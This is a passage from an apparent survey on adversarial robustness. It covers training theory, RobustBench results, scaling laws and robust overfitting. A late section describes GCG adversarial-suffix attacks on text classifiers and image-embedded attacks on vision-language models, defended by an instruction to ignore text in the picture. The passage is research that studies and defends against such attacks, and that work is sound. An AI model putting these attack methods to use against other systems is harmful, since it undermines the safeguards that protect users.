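Small changes to training can remove the problem. Li and colleagues proved that if each example is labeled with its cluster, a two-layer ReLU network learns the clusters separately. Combining the network's outputs into the original two classes gives a classifier that withstands perturbations on the order of √d, the best possible. However, someone has to supply the cluster labels.

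Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two labels but change the neurons. They raise each neuron's ReLU output to the power q and divide the result by the length of the neuron's weight vector raised to the power q − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector, raised to the power q − 1. A neuron that points halfway between many clusters then responds weakly to all of them.

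Min and Vidal's clusters have centres of length 1, all at right angles. With k clusters, a ReLU classifier built from two average directions fails at a radius of about 1/√k. A classifier with one direction for each cluster and a power of at least 2 withstands almost √2/2, or 0.71, for any k. In 2024, they proved this only for classifiers they had constructed and conjectured that training would find such classifiers. They proved the conjecture for powers above 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), which also shows that no classifier withstands a radius of √2/2 on these data.

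The earlier comparison of weights suggests why the power q must exceed 2. For 12 positive clusters, separate neurons need 12 units of weight at any power, while a shared neuron needs 12^(q/2), which is 3.5 units for an ordinary ReLU, 12 for a square and 42 for a cube. Sharing therefore needs less weight only when q is below 2. This is only a heuristic, because the 2025 proof follows the path of training and uses a squared loss, to which margin maximisation does not apply.

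In an experiment with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with cubed outputs was nearly as robust as possible. An ordinary ReLU network was not, and using four layers, a tanh activation or a linear classifier did not solve the problem. The theorem requires small initial weights, the same number of examples from each cluster and little noise within clusters. The new activation works because it suits the shape of these data, and data from photographs may have a different shape.

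### Guarantees for adversarial training

All these theorems about gradient descent concern ordinary training. Training on perturbed inputs changes the objective, and for simple models there are proofs that it finds a robust classifier. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, for logistic regression under ℓ∞ perturbations, gradient descent converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin after the worst perturbation of each training example. An earlier proof needed step sizes on the order of e^(−√d), where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images that is about 10^−24, which is far too small to be useful.

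*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that receive labelled examples in their input and classify a new one. When adversarial training adjusts only the last layer of a two-layer model, gradient flow reaches the lowest possible robust error, given enough training data and some other conditions.

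In both cases, the worst perturbation has a formula like the one with ‖w‖₁, and the resulting loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Neither is true of a deep network with all its layers trained, so these proofs do not extend to it.

### The failure of one algorithm

A theorem that gradient flow finds fragile networks is much weaker than a theorem that robust learning is hard. Frei and colleagues point out that on their clusters, when the noise is small, the nearest-neighbour classifier is accurate and withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d. It runs in polynomial time and needs little more than one example from each cluster. None of the five explanations for the lack of robust classifiers fits this task, because an efficient learner exists and is well known.

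In the tasks based on cryptography, no change of activation, labels or training method can help, since the proofs cover every efficient algorithm. The law of robustness applies even to learners with unlimited computing power, but only if they must output a network of limited size, so using a larger network removes the obstacle.

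## Robust accuracy measured in trained models

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a network classifies correctly at every point in the perturbation set, or 1 minus the robust error. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best published figure was 47% in 2018, and the leading figure on the main public leaderboard was about 75% in July 2026. The five explanations differ on why even the leading network fails on about a quarter of the images.

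### What an attack measures

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three of them follow gradients and the fourth uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. A defence may work better against these four attacks than against others, so RobustBench also accepts attacks designed for a specific network and aims to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for that network.

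The choice of attack can noticeably change the measured robust accuracy. The top network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. Its accuracy is 78.2% against 50 steps of projected gradient descent but 75.3% against AutoAttack, a difference of about 290 of the 10,000 test images.

### The leading results

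*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the leading entries and two strong results that were not on the leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 transformer comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), and the ImageNet one comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

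| Dataset, norm and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Top of leaderboard | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Top of leaderboard | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Top of leaderboard | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Top of leaderboard | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
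| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

The last column gives the highest standard accuracy of any network, whatever its architecture, so part of the gap comes from differences in architecture. On ImageNet, Bunzel could pair every robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, and the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images. If the classes are as far apart as the samples suggest, the separation theorem implies that this loss of accuracy is unnecessary, so at least some of it must come from training.

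The ImageNet transformer has a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues kept the computation manageable by training mostly on images 84 pixels wide with a two-step attack, then briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. They used more than a billion images from the web, with captions in place of labels. The model's robust accuracy was 11.4 points above the previous record. But the network was about five times larger than its predecessors and the dataset about a thousand times larger, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from each.

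### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Separating these effects requires varying them independently, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues did on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) ranging from 35.5 for the worst to 1.65 for the best. FID measures image quality by comparing generated images with real ones, and is 0 for a perfect match.

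One of their formulas predicts the loss on test images from the number of parameters p, the number of training images m and the FID, written F:

loss = E(1 + F)^u + A/p^a + B(1 + F)^v/m^b.

The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The loss combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. Only better images can reduce the first term, which is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images. The formula also predicted results well for two generators that were not used to fit it.

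The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to p times m. According to the formula, p and m should grow at nearly the same rate when more computation is available, so ten times the computation should go to a network about 3 times larger and a dataset about 3.3 times larger. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7%, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% with 79 million parameters. With more computation, they reached 73.7%, a record at the time.

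The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the record network used. Running them would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

A prediction this far beyond the data could easily be wrong. It also covers only one family of networks and one training method, so even if correct, it would not limit what other learners can achieve. The transformers of Wu and colleagues already improve on that family in efficiency. Their smaller model reached 71.3% with a third as many parameters as the 267-million-parameter network and a little over half the computation per image.

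### Perturbed images that mislead people

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the missing 10% could be due to a fault in the benchmark. AutoAttack had found 2,629 perturbed images that their best network misclassified. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 tried to label them. On average, the people labeled about 64% of them correctly, 25 percentage points lower than their accuracy on the same images before the attack.

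The researchers counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

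If people labelled all the remaining perturbed images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The agreement is suggestive, but the study was small and its three participants all belonged to the research team. The attack also targeted the network rather than the participants, and images designed to fool a different network would give a different figure.

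A robust classifier may still exist even if some perturbed images are invalid. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, and Dai and colleagues found that the lowest possible robust error on the training set is 0 even at a distance of 2. A classifier could therefore give all perturbed versions of the training images their original labels. It would have to label as horses some pictures that people see as cats, so at this radius the constant-in-the-ball convention no longer always matches human judgment.

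The first explanation also doesn't account for most of the failures. Of the 2,629 images, 1,902 were valid. With the invalid ones removed, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people.

### Generated images and the information in CIFAR-10

More training images raise robust accuracy, as the subsampling experiments of 2018 and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also found. This seems to favour the third explanation, a shortage of examples, but the success of generated images complicates it.

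Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. Robust accuracy against a 40-step attack was 56.9% with real images alone, 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one, and 73.6% with generated images alone.

The diffusion model had learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so these generated images contained no new information about the world, unlike the 500,000 photographs that Carmon and colleagues added. The model contributed only the assumptions built into its design. The original images were therefore enough to find a much more robust classifier than direct adversarial training found. For this part of the gap, the fifth explanation fits best, that an efficient method existed but researchers had not yet discovered it.

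The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, and Wu and colleagues trained for a fixed time without checking when to stop.

### Robust overfitting

When training stops matters much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where continuing after a network fits its training images usually does little harm. Continuing adversarial training often causes robust overfitting, in which robust error keeps falling on the training images but starts to rise on new ones. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found in 2020 that stopping when robust error on new images was near its lowest helped about as much as the more elaborate training methods of the time.

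Researchers commonly use early stopping: they set aside 1,024 training images and keep the version of the network that classifies them most accurately under attack. Training with slightly uncertain labels, such as 90% "cat" instead of 100%, can also help. Early stopping may be unnecessary with enough generated images. Wu and colleagues' larger transformer improved from 72.2% to 75.0% when they trained it five times as long.

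Robust overfitting resembles the failure of proper learners, but More and colleagues showed that fitting wrong labels can produce the same pattern, so the resemblance does not confirm the theory.

The bagging theorems suggest another remedy, which is to train networks on different subsamples and have them vote. The two leading CIFAR-10 results do not test Hanneke and Shaeiri's suggestion, because neither training recipe includes such a vote. Both recipes average the weights of a single network over the course of training, but every version of that network learns from the same images, whereas the counting proof requires each example to be missing from half of the training sets. Bagging would also give each network fewer distinct images, and the vote would have to make up for that loss.

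### Large datasets without adversarial training

Ordinary training might make a model robust if it uses enough images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet photographs in six ways, including random changes, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects, and artistic styles. They measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change.

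The average attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The trend for training images gives a rate of about 36% for the smallest dataset and 23% for the largest. Halving the 23% would take about 4,000 times as many images as the largest dataset contains. The two trends overlap because the larger models tended to have larger datasets. Careful selection of images seemed to matter too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images did not quite match it.

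These figures are not robust errors, because the attacks had no size limit and did not use the model's gradients to search for the worst change. A model could resist all six attacks and still fail after a tiny perturbation designed for it. The study therefore provides little evidence about the five explanations, but it shows that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Networks that Zimmerli and colleagues trained on the geometric patterns were robust to new shapes but not to new colours.

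### Text classifiers and the strength of the training attack

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how the cost of robustness changes with the size of a language model. Canale preregistered the analysis and used data released by Howe and colleagues, who had adversarially trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as spam detection. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose a string of text to add to the input.

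Canale calculated how much computation each classifier needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% while losing no more than two percentage points of standard accuracy. On the spam task, this computation grew in proportion to model size raised to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger needed about four times the computation but only about 40% as many training examples. Pretraining computation grew in direct proportion to model size, so the computation needed for defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

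The exponent may be too low because Howe and colleagues trained the smaller models for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably increased the computation used to train them. The four smallest models were all trained the same way, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the difference in training mattered. The target also assumed an attack of fixed strength, whereas Howe and colleagues found that, for a model of a given size, extra computation currently helps attackers more than defenders.

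Models trained against a weaker attack, which tries random text, did not meet the target at any size. GCG still succeeded against them at least 15% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Models of the same sizes met the target on the same tasks when they trained against GCG, so neither the lack of a robust classifier nor a shortage of original examples can explain the difference. The weaker attack failed to find the errors that training needed to correct.

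If the second explanation were right, and robust classification took more computation than a network normally uses, letting a model use more computation on each answer might help. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, found that it helps mainly when a model is already fairly robust. They attacked models that answer questions about images and added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. The instruction made the attack much harder on a model with extensive adversarial training, but did not protect a model with none. They also cite a test in which longer reasoning by OpenAI's o1 lowered the success rate of image attacks only from 46% to 39%. These results are weak evidence against the second explanation, since written reasoning may be the wrong kind of extra computation.

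### Why learning curves cannot identify the obstacle

A learning curve shows how one learner's robust accuracy changes with the number of training examples, whereas the third explanation concerns the best possible learner, with no limit on running time. A curve that rises slowly may therefore mean either that the examples contain too little information or that the learner cannot extract it.

No benchmark can always distinguish whether the obstacle to robust accuracy is data or computation. In the tasks with a random table φ, the obstacle is data, because every learner needs exponentially many examples. If a pseudorandom function with a short key fills in the table instead, a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier, and the obstacle is computation. Every efficient learner would still have almost the same curve, close to chance, because a learner that did noticeably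 better could be used to distinguish the pseudorandom table from a random one.

A rising learning curve is ambiguous too, because extra examples can make up for an inefficient algorithm. For example, before Zadik and colleagues published their lattice method in 2021, a rising curve on one of the problems it solves would have looked like evidence of a data shortage. The obstacle was that nobody had found an efficient algorithm that needed fewer examples.
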